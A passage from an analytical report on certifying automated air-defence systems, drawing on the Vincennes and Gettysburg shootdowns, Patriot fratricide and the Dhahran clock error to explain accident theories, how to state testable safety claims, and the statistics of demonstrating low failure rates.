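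The Americans broadcast five warnings on a military distress frequency, which airliners were not expected to answer, and four on the civilian one. The warnings identified the aircraft by its course and speed, and Fogarty judged that a pilot could not easily tell who was meant. This pilot was probably not listening, since he was climbing after takeoff and talking to two sets of controllers. Meanwhile, one of the cruiser's guns had jammed. An officer swung the ship round at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the fight.

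Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point because the ship had detected no fighter radar. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, he began hearing reports that it was losing height and gaining speed. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later. They hit the airliner eight nautical miles away after another 21 seconds, killing everyone on board.

According to Fogarty, the captain made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a threat. General George Crist, who headed Central Command and endorsed Fogarty's report, thought the captain made the actual decision in less than a minute.

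### What the crew reported and what the computer recorded

The message that the Vincennes sent after the shootdown gave the aircraft's range and bearing correctly. Almost everything else in it was wrong.

| | Ship's message | Computer's record at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Course | 185 degrees | about 211 degrees |
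| IFF | Mode II and Mode III | Mode III only |

The error in the reported course is small but important. From the position in the message, a course of 185 degrees leads exactly to the ship, whereas the recorded positions and course would have taken the airliner past it at a distance of three or four nautical miles. A fighter with missiles would still have been a threat at that distance, but the recorded track was not that of an aircraft diving at the Vincennes.

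The crew, rather than Aegis, identified the aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". A person also had to authorise the launch, so in the terms used for Patriot this was a semi-automatic engagement. The logs even show that the equipment delayed the crew. One operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles, while the officer who had to approve the request pressed the wrong sequence of buttons.

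Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. The officer advising Rogers on the air battle had a readout in front of him that showed the aircraft climbing, but he did not check it because he trusted the sailors who were calling out a descent. "Data to me doesn't mean anything," he told the inquiry, explaining that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. This is the opposite of automation bias. A certifier who had learned only from Patriot might have recommended the wrong fix, since the Army's later advice to question the computer would not have saved this airliner.

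Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought neither the F-14 label nor the reported descent was critical, because an unknown aircraft coming from a military airfield, closing on the ship and ignoring warnings would have looked hostile anyway.

If Crowe was right, the safety problem was worse than a crew's mistakes, because the rules and the geography would have led a well-informed captain to shoot too. The timing of the shot fits both his view and the view that the crew's mistakes led to it. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, where he had permission to shoot, and fired within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report that the aircraft was descending, which suggests that the report may have prompted him. But the aircraft was also nearing 10 miles, inside which his missiles were less likely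 to work.

The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes, followed the same track, which allows a rough comparison. The captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his sailors took it for a regular airliner. His decision was easier because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not coming towards him. Still, a less advanced ship had the information needed to judge the aircraft correctly.

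### Why the crew reported a descent

The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the senior officers. Three others supported his account, though Crowe was not sure that they had reached that conclusion independently. Fogarty could not explain the reports and asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist.

The specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously changed the data to fit. His behavior supports this: he thought the officer above him was weak and took the lead himself, he used every gap on the voice circuit to repeat his warnings, and by the end he was shouting. But the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and their idea would fit almost any error that agreed with what a crew expected. Fogarty also allowed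 for a simpler possibility, that the coordinator read out the range, which was falling, and either he or his listeners mistook it for the altitude.

The airliner's fall better explains the remembered figure of 7,800 feet. The plane was at about that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. At least some of the crew apparently remembered a real altitude but placed it at the wrong time, so their memories are a poor guide to what they saw before the launch.

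Captain Rogers had a different explanation, which Dotterway (1992) sets out and supports in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while the Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 without alerting anyone. Another American ship then assigned 4474 to an A-6, a Navy attack aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman, and a British destroyer passed that track to the Vincennes.

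Rogers said he asked what 4474 was doing as the airliner neared the 20-mile point. Someone typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and read off the height and speed of the A-6, which was descending and accelerating.

Fogarty's timeline confirms much of this. It records the change of number, the British report of a friendly aircraft as 4474, and an operator calling up that track for five seconds during the relevant minute. That aircraft was at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots in the ship's message. The airliner had not exceeded 385 knots, though the wrong speed, like the wrong height, may have come from the falling wreck. Fogarty's report rules out one kind of track mix-up on the data link, two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but this does not refute Rogers's argument, which is about 4474.

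Dotterway goes too far in concluding that stress mattered less than Fogarty's team believed. A five-second look at the wrong aircraft's data can explain the first report of a descent, but not why several people kept repeating it for the next minute or so with the right figures in front of them. She also relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the matter. Most likely, a false reading started the error and the crew was too sure of an attack to notice it.

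The display made such an error harder to catch. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched showed a track's position, speed and direction but could not show its altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, they had to compare successive altitude readings on a small readout. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and Fogarty recommended making the IFF gate follow the selected track.

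These faults are more useful to a certifier than the diagnosis of stress because engineers can reproduce them outside combat. They can run simple laboratory tests in which two ships report one aircraft under different track numbers and a third ship reuses the freed number, or in which an operator leaves a gate over a busy airfield.

### What earlier tests had asked of crews

Congress set up an office in 1983 to make the Pentagon's operational tests more realistic. *Weapons Testing* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, reviewed that effort in the same month as the shootdown. It covered six weapon systems. According to Time magazine, Aegis was one of them.

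GAO found that the tests reproduced combat stress poorly because participants knew the test range. A crew that knows the range can guess roughly when a target will come and from which direction. Officials had also changed approved test plans in ways that reduced realism and favoured the weapon, and contractors' staff had monitored tests on site. These findings cover the six programmes together, so they do not measure how much easier the Aegis tests were than combat. But guessing matters particularly for an air defence ship, because a crew expecting a target drone practises hitting it without having to consider whether it is an airliner.

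The Vincennes's own training had a similar gap. The ship had the Navy's top readiness ratings. In May 1988, off the Philippines, it fired two missiles successfully and picked out 17 attacking aircraft from heavy air traffic. It did this mainly with Mode IV, an encrypted IFF mode that friendly military aircraft answer. Neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner would have answered it. The exercise tested whether the crew could tell friends from enemies, but on 3 July they had to tell enemies from civilians. The ship had also missed two exercises for crews bound for the Gulf because it deployed at short notice.

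Fogarty wanted later missile exercises to include drones that flew like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated enemies. He also noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for use in the open ocean, where a captain has time and there is little civilian traffic. The capability of its missiles, he added, could now exceed its ability to identify their targets. The Navy had taken a system into a setting it was not designed for, as had happened with the logic that Patriot inherited from Safeguard.

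### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired on two American jets over the Red Sea. It was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose aircraft had just attacked the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. A year later, the Navy published a heavily redacted investigation and a short official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

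A Navy ship recognises its own jets mainly by their replies to IFF queries and by the positions they share over Link 16, a radio data network. Both systems had been failing on the Gettysburg for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the fullest account, lists outdated IFF replies, encrypted replies that did not appear, and replies that the system did not match to the shared radar picture. Link 16 dropped out repeatedly, and Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours on the evening of the strike.

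The Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strike. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders sent some of the strike jets to help with the defence, a decision that surprised the cruiser's captain. As the jets returned, the watch in the combat information centre changed. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and did not restore it until shortly before the engagement. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems as well.

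The Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back, so two F/A-18s on their way to the carrier appeared as "unknown". The ship mistook the leading jet for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it. The jet's two crew members watched the missile climb, assumed it was meant for a drone, then saw it turn towards them and ejected just in time. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet, but did not fire. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, yet the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

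Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. TWZ gives the quote as "neither responsible nor prudent". The investigators also blamed others up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology.

In 1988 the Navy concluded that Rogers had acted prudently. The two verdicts don't show that he made the better decision, because Fogarty and Crist judged him on what his crew had told him, while the later investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain on all the information available to him. Rogers would have fared badly by the later standard, because his ship's computer held the correct height, speed and IFF code. The Gettysburg's captain had worse equipment. A certifier who uses such reports as evidence should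 give little weight to the verdict and look instead at what information was available, what reached the person deciding, and why the two differed.

### Why combat experience did not prevent the error

By December 2024 the Navy had gained a lot of combat experience, but little of it was relevant to this mistake. The Houthis had tried to attack its forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and more than 30 of its ships had taken part in the fighting.

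Other crews had most of the combat experience in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg had arrived there only three or four days before the shootdown. It had operated with the carrier group on seven of the previous 45 days, and an official of the group told investigators that their joint training had meant going down a list with no time to repeat anything.

Shooting down drones and missiles also gives a crew little practice at identifying a friendly jet with no visible IFF reply. Repeated attacks may even have made the error more likely by leading crews to expect a missile. Similarly, sailors in 1988 could reasonably have learned that the aircraft they challenged were nearly always military. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial, though more than 1,700 commercial flights passed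 through a single control centre in one week. Neither investigation tested this effect on the crews, so it remains a plausible guess.

The Navy had not repaired the IFF despite all this combat. After the shootdown, officials found that the fault also affected other ships, including some that were not cruisers. One official told reporters it was "across the board". The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis software. An IFF fault of this kind does not stop a ship from hitting a drone, so it can persist through a long run of successful engagements.

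Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total accumulated risk in the strike group. Each fault was perhaps tolerable by itself. A ship can manage with poor IFF if Link 16 shows where its jets are, or without reliable IFF or Link 16 if the crew knows the flight plan. Nobody assessed the combined effect of the faults, and by the time the jets returned, the Gettysburg was operating in conditions for which no sensible authority would have approved it.

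### Three theories of the accidents

Scholars disagree about why such accidents happen, and a certifier would look for problems in different places depending on which of the main theories they followed. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these theories in *Machine Failing* (2024) and adds his own.

"Normal accidents" theory holds that accidents are inevitable in some systems because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and events move too quickly for anyone to step in. Tight central control suits fast-moving events, but unforeseen interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, and an organisation cannot fully have both.

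The Vincennes shootdown fits this very well. A gate left in place, an unusual layer of air, a late departure and a recycled track number were each harmless alone, and no designer would have thought to test them together during a gun battle. The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 fits too, since commanders had added a safeguard to Patriot that turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns fit less well. Patriot's rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles was too broad, and exercises had already shown that IFF was unreliable. Aboard the Gettysburg, sailors had watched the equipment fail for weeks. Those accidents were foreseeable, and a routine handover between watches might have prevented one of them, so "inevitable" seems the wrong word for it.

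The rival school studies "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. It attributes their safety to habits such as listening to experts of any rank, learning from small failures, and giving authority to whoever knows most. On this view the Gettysburg is a clear example of failure, with faults that nobody passed on and what the Navy called a lack of "forceful backup". The same is true of the Patriot unit in Jordan, which saw false missile tracks before the war but did not warn the units in Kuwait.

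The Gettysburg shootdown is awkward for this school, however, because the ship was escorting a US Navy aircraft carrier, and those carriers are among its favourite examples of reliability. The school's supporters can reply that they claim only that organisations can be reliable, not that they always will be. But the theory then risks explaining any accident after the fact, because investigators can find poor communication behind nearly all of them. The Vincennes shootdown is also a problem for the theory, because the captain did defer to experienced people, including an adviser with five years aboard, and they were wrong.

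Ding argues that both schools start too late, when the system is already in service. In the military's usual "waterfall" process for buying software, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and the people who will use it see it only near the end, when changes are expensive. He blames this process for confusing controls, dangers that developers miss but a user would have pointed out, and known problems that remain because it is too late to redesign anything. As an example of a missed danger, he cites the Patriot battery that failed to stop a Scud at Dhahran in 1991, where 28 American soldiers died. Its clock lost accuracy the longer it ran, but the specialists who knew this had not expected crews to leave it running so long without a restart.

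The Patriot missile system's history strongly supports his argument. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. Testers had also seen Patriot's computer misclassify tracks years before it did so over Kuwait.

Part of the argument holds for the Vincennes. The large display did not show altitude, the IFF gate did not move with the aircraft, and the system changed the aircraft's track number without alerting the crew. These were all design choices, and a few days with a working crew might have exposed them. Fogarty's report does not show why the designers made them. Late consultation with sailors is a likely reason, but engineers who consulted them early might still have built for the open ocean, because the sailors expected to fight there.

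The Gettysburg shootdown is a fairer test of Ding's theory, because he published before the Navy released its findings and could not have fitted the theory to them. It partly supports him. The IFF fault lay in software across the fleet, and crews had been putting up with it. But Navy officials told TWZ that contractors had corrected such faults quickly over the previous two years, so a slow design process was not the whole obstacle. The contractors could have started fixing this one sooner if someone had reported it as a danger to friendly aircraft. Communication between users and developers broke down, as Ding describes, but it did so after the system entered service, a stage that the high-reliability school covers more fully than his theory does.

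The theories are therefore less opposed than their proponents tend to suggest. Late feedback best explains why the traps were there, and poor organisation explains why people who had seen a trap did not warn the next crew. Normal accidents theory explains why a crew that had done nothing unusual could set off several at once. Before approval, a certifier can do most about late feedback and poor organisation, by asking for every complaint operators have made about a system, including those about faults that never stopped it from hitting a target.

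## Setting a tolerable failure rate and counting the tests needed

A certifier can learn from operators' complaints what goes wrong with a system, but rarely how often. To find the failure rate, the certifier needs a numerical claim and enough trials to test it.

### Writing a claim that a test could disprove

No test result would clearly contradict the claim that "Patriot is safe for friendly aircraft". A testable claim has to state the failure, the unit of exposure, the operating conditions, the tolerable rate and the confidence required. One might read:

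> In automatic mode, the computer will classify an aircraft as a missile on fewer than 2.4 of every million friendly or civil sorties. This claim applies for up to 24 hours after a restart, when up to one aircraft in ten gives no valid IFF reply and up to ten radars of the same type are nearby. The evidence must support the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. The claim counts misclassifications instead of shots because they happen more often and testers can record them without firing. They are also dangerous, because a jet that the computer labels a missile can be fired on without a person making the decision. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a US Army manual that lets Patriot crews engage aircraft only when a person makes the firing decision, but says that they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation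 missiles automatically.

Missed threats need a separate claim from wrongful engagements, because a change that reduces one often increases the other. A system that never fires would meet any limit on wrongful engagements while missing every threat. The narrower missile criteria that the British board wanted would have prevented the attack on the Tornado, but they might let an unfamiliar missile through.

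The balance between the two errors depends on what the battery is protecting. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, whose work Brookings describes, argues that forces could accept more risk to the machine and take a closer look before firing. That makes sense for an uncrewed system defending itself, but much less for a battery defending a city. The same weapon may therefore need different tolerable failure rates for different jobs.

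### Dhahran: the running time missing from the claim

Operating conditions are the easiest part of a claim to get wrong because designers may not notice their own assumptions. The standard example is the clock error that let a Scud missile through at Dhahran on 25 February 1991.

Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second from when it was switched on and converted the count into seconds. The conversion used only 24 binary digits, which introduced a small error that grew with the count. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the time was wrong by 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and by about a third of a second after 100 hours.

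The computer used the time to predict where a Scud would appear next. It searched a "range gate" around that position and ignored everything outside. After eight hours of running, the gate was 55 metres off, a shift of 20 per cent. The Army's project office said that the system would lose a Scud when the shift reached 50 per cent, after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its gate was nearly 700 metres off.

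Engineers had designed Patriot to move around Europe, staying only a few hours in each place, and to shoot at aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. The error grew with both the running time and the target's speed. The battery could have run for about 50 hours with the same gate before losing a target flying at twice the speed of sound.

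The Army had a warning two weeks earlier, when Israeli data showed the 20 per cent shift. Officials thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual and did not calculate how long a battery could safely run. They corrected the software and told crews that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have avoided the problem by switching the system off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

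A hundred thousand tests on a freshly started computer would not have revealed this fault. If the safety claim had included a maximum running time, somebody would have had to choose a number, and a single endurance test, like the one the Army ran after the war, could have checked it.

### Two shootdowns and several failure rates

The same record can look alarming or excellent depending on the unit of exposure. Patriot's fratricide rate in 2003 was 18 per cent per engagement, but this rests on only two of 11 engagements. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, therefore runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

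The coalition flew 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, according to the Defense Science Board, so there was one fratricide per 20,500 sorties. The Board noted that the 60 or so Patriot batteries deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every battery had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, or one fratricide per 1.2 million.

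An officer deciding whether to trust Patriot's choice of target needs to know what share of its engagements were wrong, while a pilot about to fly past the battery needs to know the risk per sortie.

The figure of one per 20,500 probably understates the risk from Patriot. After the second shootdown, on 2 April, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, so later flights were in much less danger. If the coalition flew at a steady pace, only about 19,000 sorties took place before then, which gives a rate of roughly one in 10,000. Many of those flights never came near a Patriot, so the risk to the ones that did was higher still. Two events are also too few for a precise estimate. Even with all 41,000 sorties counted, the 95 per cent interval runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

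### How a rare error can produce a third of the alarms

Nobody has published how often Patriot's computer mistakes a friendly sortie for a missile. Suppose it does so once in 10,000 friendly sorties, which means it handles 99.99 per cent of them correctly.

It would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties. If it also detected all nine real missiles, the crews would see about 13 alarms, 31 per cent of them false. With the same software and traffic but 900 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of encountered objects that are threats. In 2003 there was one missile for roughly every 4,600 friendly sorties.

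This arithmetic underlies the Defense Science Board's criticism of Patriot's operating philosophy. It also means that a certifier cannot assume the share of alarms that were correct in an exercise will hold in combat. An exercise with ten target drones and a dozen friendly aircraft will make almost any system's alarms look trustworthy. The false-alarm rate per friendly sortie carries over better, provided the friendly aircraft in the exercise behave as they would in war. The certifier can combine that rate with the traffic expected in a particular campaign.

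### Counting the failure-free trials

To set a tolerable rate, the authority must first decide how many accidents are acceptable, a decision that cannot be derived from statistics. Suppose it accepts an expected 0.1 false alarms in a campaign of 41,000 sorties, or a false alarm in about one such campaign out of ten. Dividing 0.1 by 41,000 gives the example claim's rate of 2.4 false alarms per million sorties.

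The number of trials follows from a short calculation. If the chance of failure in one trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

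By the same rule, bounding the false alarm rate at 2.4 per million takes about 1.2 million trials without a false alarm. That is 30 campaigns the size of the 2003 invasion. At 100 test flights a day, the trials would take more than 33 years.

One false alarm during testing raises the required total to about 1.9 million trials, because the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the earlier trials were run on a version that nobody will use, so strictly the count starts again.

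The same reasoning shows that a short run of successes proves little about how often a system misses threats. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 was nine successes out of nine. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact equation gives a 95 per cent lower bound of 72 per cent on the success rate, so the record is compatible with a system that misses one missile in four.

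Testers can run far fewer trials if they concentrate on the dangerous cases. Suppose one aircraft in 100 gives no valid IFF reply, and all false alarms come from those aircraft. The tolerable rate among them is then 100 times higher, about 2.4 in 10,000. In that case, 12,000 failure-free trials with silent transponders would be enough. But both assumptions need evidence. In 2003 the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, so the share of silent aircraft may have been well above one in 100. Ghost tracks can also cause false alarms even when the real aircraft replies correctly.

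### When a million trials are worth much less

In peacetime, the computer can classify passing aircraft with no missiles loaded, but most of these trials would be nearly identical. A radar that tracks 1,000 flights a day would collect 1.2 million in a little over three years, mostly airliners on the same few routes with working transponders. The software gives the same answer to the same input, so the thousandth airliner on a route adds almost nothing to the first.

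The rule of three assumes that trials are drawn at random from the conditions the claim covers and that each result is independent of the others. False alarms tend not to be independent, because a single cause can produce several of them, as probably happened in 2003 when 15 false missiles appeared on one battery's screen.

Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If trials come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are on a scale from 0 to 1, then n trials are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a ρ of only 0.05, 1.2 million flights in daily groups of 1,000 are equivalent to about 24,000 independent flights. Testers will seldom know ρ before they see some failures, so it is safer to vary the days, places, radar settings and neighbouring units as much as possible.

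Testing one battery can also understate the risk of deploying many. If each sortie passes ten batteries in war, there are ten chances for a false alarm, so the rate for each battery has to be ten times lower. A test with a single battery would then need about 12 million passes. The true number may be smaller, because batteries with the same software will often make the same mistake about the same aircraft, but testers can't assume that without checking.

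A rate of missed threats that testers measured correctly last year may also be wrong today, because an enemy looks for missiles and flight paths that get through rather than picking them at random.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem long ago. A usual target for the worst failures in an airliner is one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft.

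In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli rejected two ways around this. One was to track how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, then extrapolate. But the last faults appear so rarely that collecting the data takes about as long as testing for the final rate directly.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and compare their answers. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 trials, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same trial only once in 100 million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately for a simplified missile-interceptor problem. The programs failed together far more often than they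 would have if their failures were independent. Testers could measure how often two versions fail together, but for very low rates this takes as many trials as testing the pair as a single system.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". An argument he developed with Lorenzo Strigini shows why. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a system and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After n trials without failure, the chance that the next m will also be failure-free is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is about one half. A force that flew 41,000 sorties without a false alarm would, on that evidence alone, have only about an even chance of flying the next 41,000 without one.

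The system would need to have completed nine clean campaigns to have a 90 per cent chance. The rule of three gave 30 because it requires the stricter standard of 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate itself is low enough, whereas the 90 per cent here is an average over all the failure rates that remain plausible.

These arguments are strongest against targets like one in a billion. Testers can demonstrate a rate of 2.4 per million if trials are cheap and varied, but not if every trial needs a real aircraft. They may be able to add simulated trials to the real ones, but only if the simulator reproduces the errors that matter.

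### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Engineers may have analysed the design, checked parts of the code mathematically or built similar systems. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with test results, but it normally requires a full probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which nobody can justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues helped to develop, needs much less from the assessor. The assessor might state only 90 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than a, an engineering goal. The calculation then assumes the worst case that this statement allows. It treats a system that meets the goal as having a rate of exactly a, and one that misses it as having a rate just above b, the highest tolerable rate. A bad system is most likely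 to pass the tests by luck when its rate is just above b.

With prior confidence θ, the odds that the rate is tolerable after n failure-free trials are then at least

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((b − a)n)

Suppose b is 2.4 per million and the engineering goal is a tenth of that. The number of trials needed for 95 per cent confidence depends heavily on θ.

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free trials needed |
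|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.3 million |
| 80 per cent | 710,000 |
| 90 per cent | 340,000 |
| 95 per cent | none |

An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs less than a third of the trials that the rule of three requires, and one who starts with 95 per cent needs none. A realistic test programme would hardly affect either of them. Running 1,000 trials without a failure would raise the first assessor's confidence only from 90 per cent to 90.02, so nearly all the confidence in the final certificate would come from the prior.

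The developer's record, an obvious source for the 90 per cent figure, is too short to support it, because the same arithmetic applies. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of a developer's comparable systems meet such a goal would take 29 systems in a row that met it. No air defence manufacturer has built that many, and nobody could have tested each of them well enough to know whether it met the goal.

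Expert opinion is easier to get but less trustworthy. Before 2003, many Patriot users would probably have sincerely given a high figure for the system's reliability, despite the warnings from exercises, and that prior would have been badly wrong.

The best defence of the method is that certifiers rely on such judgements anyway, and writing one down as a number makes it easier to challenge. Somebody outside the programme should set the number before seeing the test results. The certificate should also state what an assessor who started at 50 per cent would conclude from the same tests, so that the person signing knows whether the system passes only with the optimistic prior.

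Ashmore, who worked at Britain's defence science laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that quantifying reliability helps to demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that engineers can do it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

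### Comparing the system with human forces

A tolerable failure rate of 2.4 per million may be too strict if people doing the same job make far more mistakes. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 suggests that people sometimes do it badly, although the public evidence is still limited.

Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, summarised press reports that blamed a single Kuwaiti fighter and said it might have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country's airspace. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, called this account uncorroborated. He also reported that three Iranian airmen had said on state television in June that their low-level raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. The airmen had an obvious reason to say so, though CENTCOM's first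 statement did mention attacks by Iranian aircraft.

Later sources add little. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that specialists who examined images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets, but that the reasons for the mistake were still not fully public in September. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three losses as friendly fire and gives no cause. No investigation findings appear to have been published by early December. A Kuwaiti fighter probably shot down at least one of the aircraft, but nobody outside the investigation can say what its pilot saw or was told.

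Another case followed on 4 December, when an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, which attributed the crash to another American aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will now say "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire", so anyone counting such incidents will have to search for both terms.

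None of this gives a human error rate. Friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es lost in the war by September, but that 75 per cent is a share of losses, just as Patriot's 18 per cent was a share of engagements. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of times pilots met friendly aircraft and held fire, which no public source gives.

The comparison also has to be with people doing the same task. Unlike a Patriot crew, a fighter pilot can sometimes fly closer and look. No unaided person could engage ballistic missiles, so the realistic alternative to automatic mode is the same system in semi-automatic mode. A certifier should compare wrongful engagements and missed missiles in the two modes, with the same traffic and the same IFF faults.

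An autonomous system and a human crew can have the same average failure rate but different risks of losing many aircraft at once. A bad software rule is present in every battery that runs it, so one unusual condition may endanger many aircraft on the same day, whereas a crew's mistake usually affects only that crew's engagements. An average of 0.1 shootdowns per campaign could mean losing one aircraft in one campaign out of ten, or ten aircraft in one campaign out of a hundred. The difference is one of degree, because one person can also cause several losses. A single pilot may have shot down all three F-15Es.

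Testers could measure a human baseline by giving crews recorded tracks and counting their errors. A crew that misidentified one friendly aircraft in 20,000 would make about three mistakes in 60,000 trials, but that is far more trials than any crew could complete. As with the software, testers would have to use mostly difficult tracks and then work out how often such tracks occur in real traffic.

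## Synthetic sensor data for target recognition

The cases that matter most to a certifier are rare in measured data, so developers often use synthetic data, which is artificially generated sensor examples, in its place. They use it to train or test a recogniser, the software that classifies what a sensor has detected. A recogniser only learns to label sensor data, unlike decision software that learns by acting in a simulator.

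Most of the published experiments use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which a radar moves past a scene and combines the echoes into an image of the ground. "Synthetic" refers to the very long antenna that the moving radar imitates, so SAR images can be real measurements. The targets are usually parked vehicles. Patriot classifies moving aircraft largely by their path and speed, so the percentages from these experiments don't apply to it, but the reasons for failure probably do.

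### How developers make the examples

One way to make synthetic sensor data is to calculate what the sensor would have recorded. For radar, the developer takes a 3D model of a vehicle, assigns a material to each surface, and calculates how radar waves would bounce off it. An exact calculation takes too long for thousands of images, so simulators use approximations. The French simulator Salsa treats the waves as rays and forms each image from a single antenna position, although a real radar combines hundreds or thousands of pulses. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that they made 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card. Graphics software can produce camera images from the same kind of model, with further assumptions about paint, light and lenses. Both methods depend on the model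 resembling the vehicle the enemy actually drives, and on the approximations keeping every detail that distinguishes one vehicle from another.

Developers can also alter measured images by shifting them, adding noise or pasting the vehicle onto another background. This keeps the real sensor's quirks, but it relies on the originals already containing the variation that matters, since shifting images of one tank doesn't show how other tanks look.

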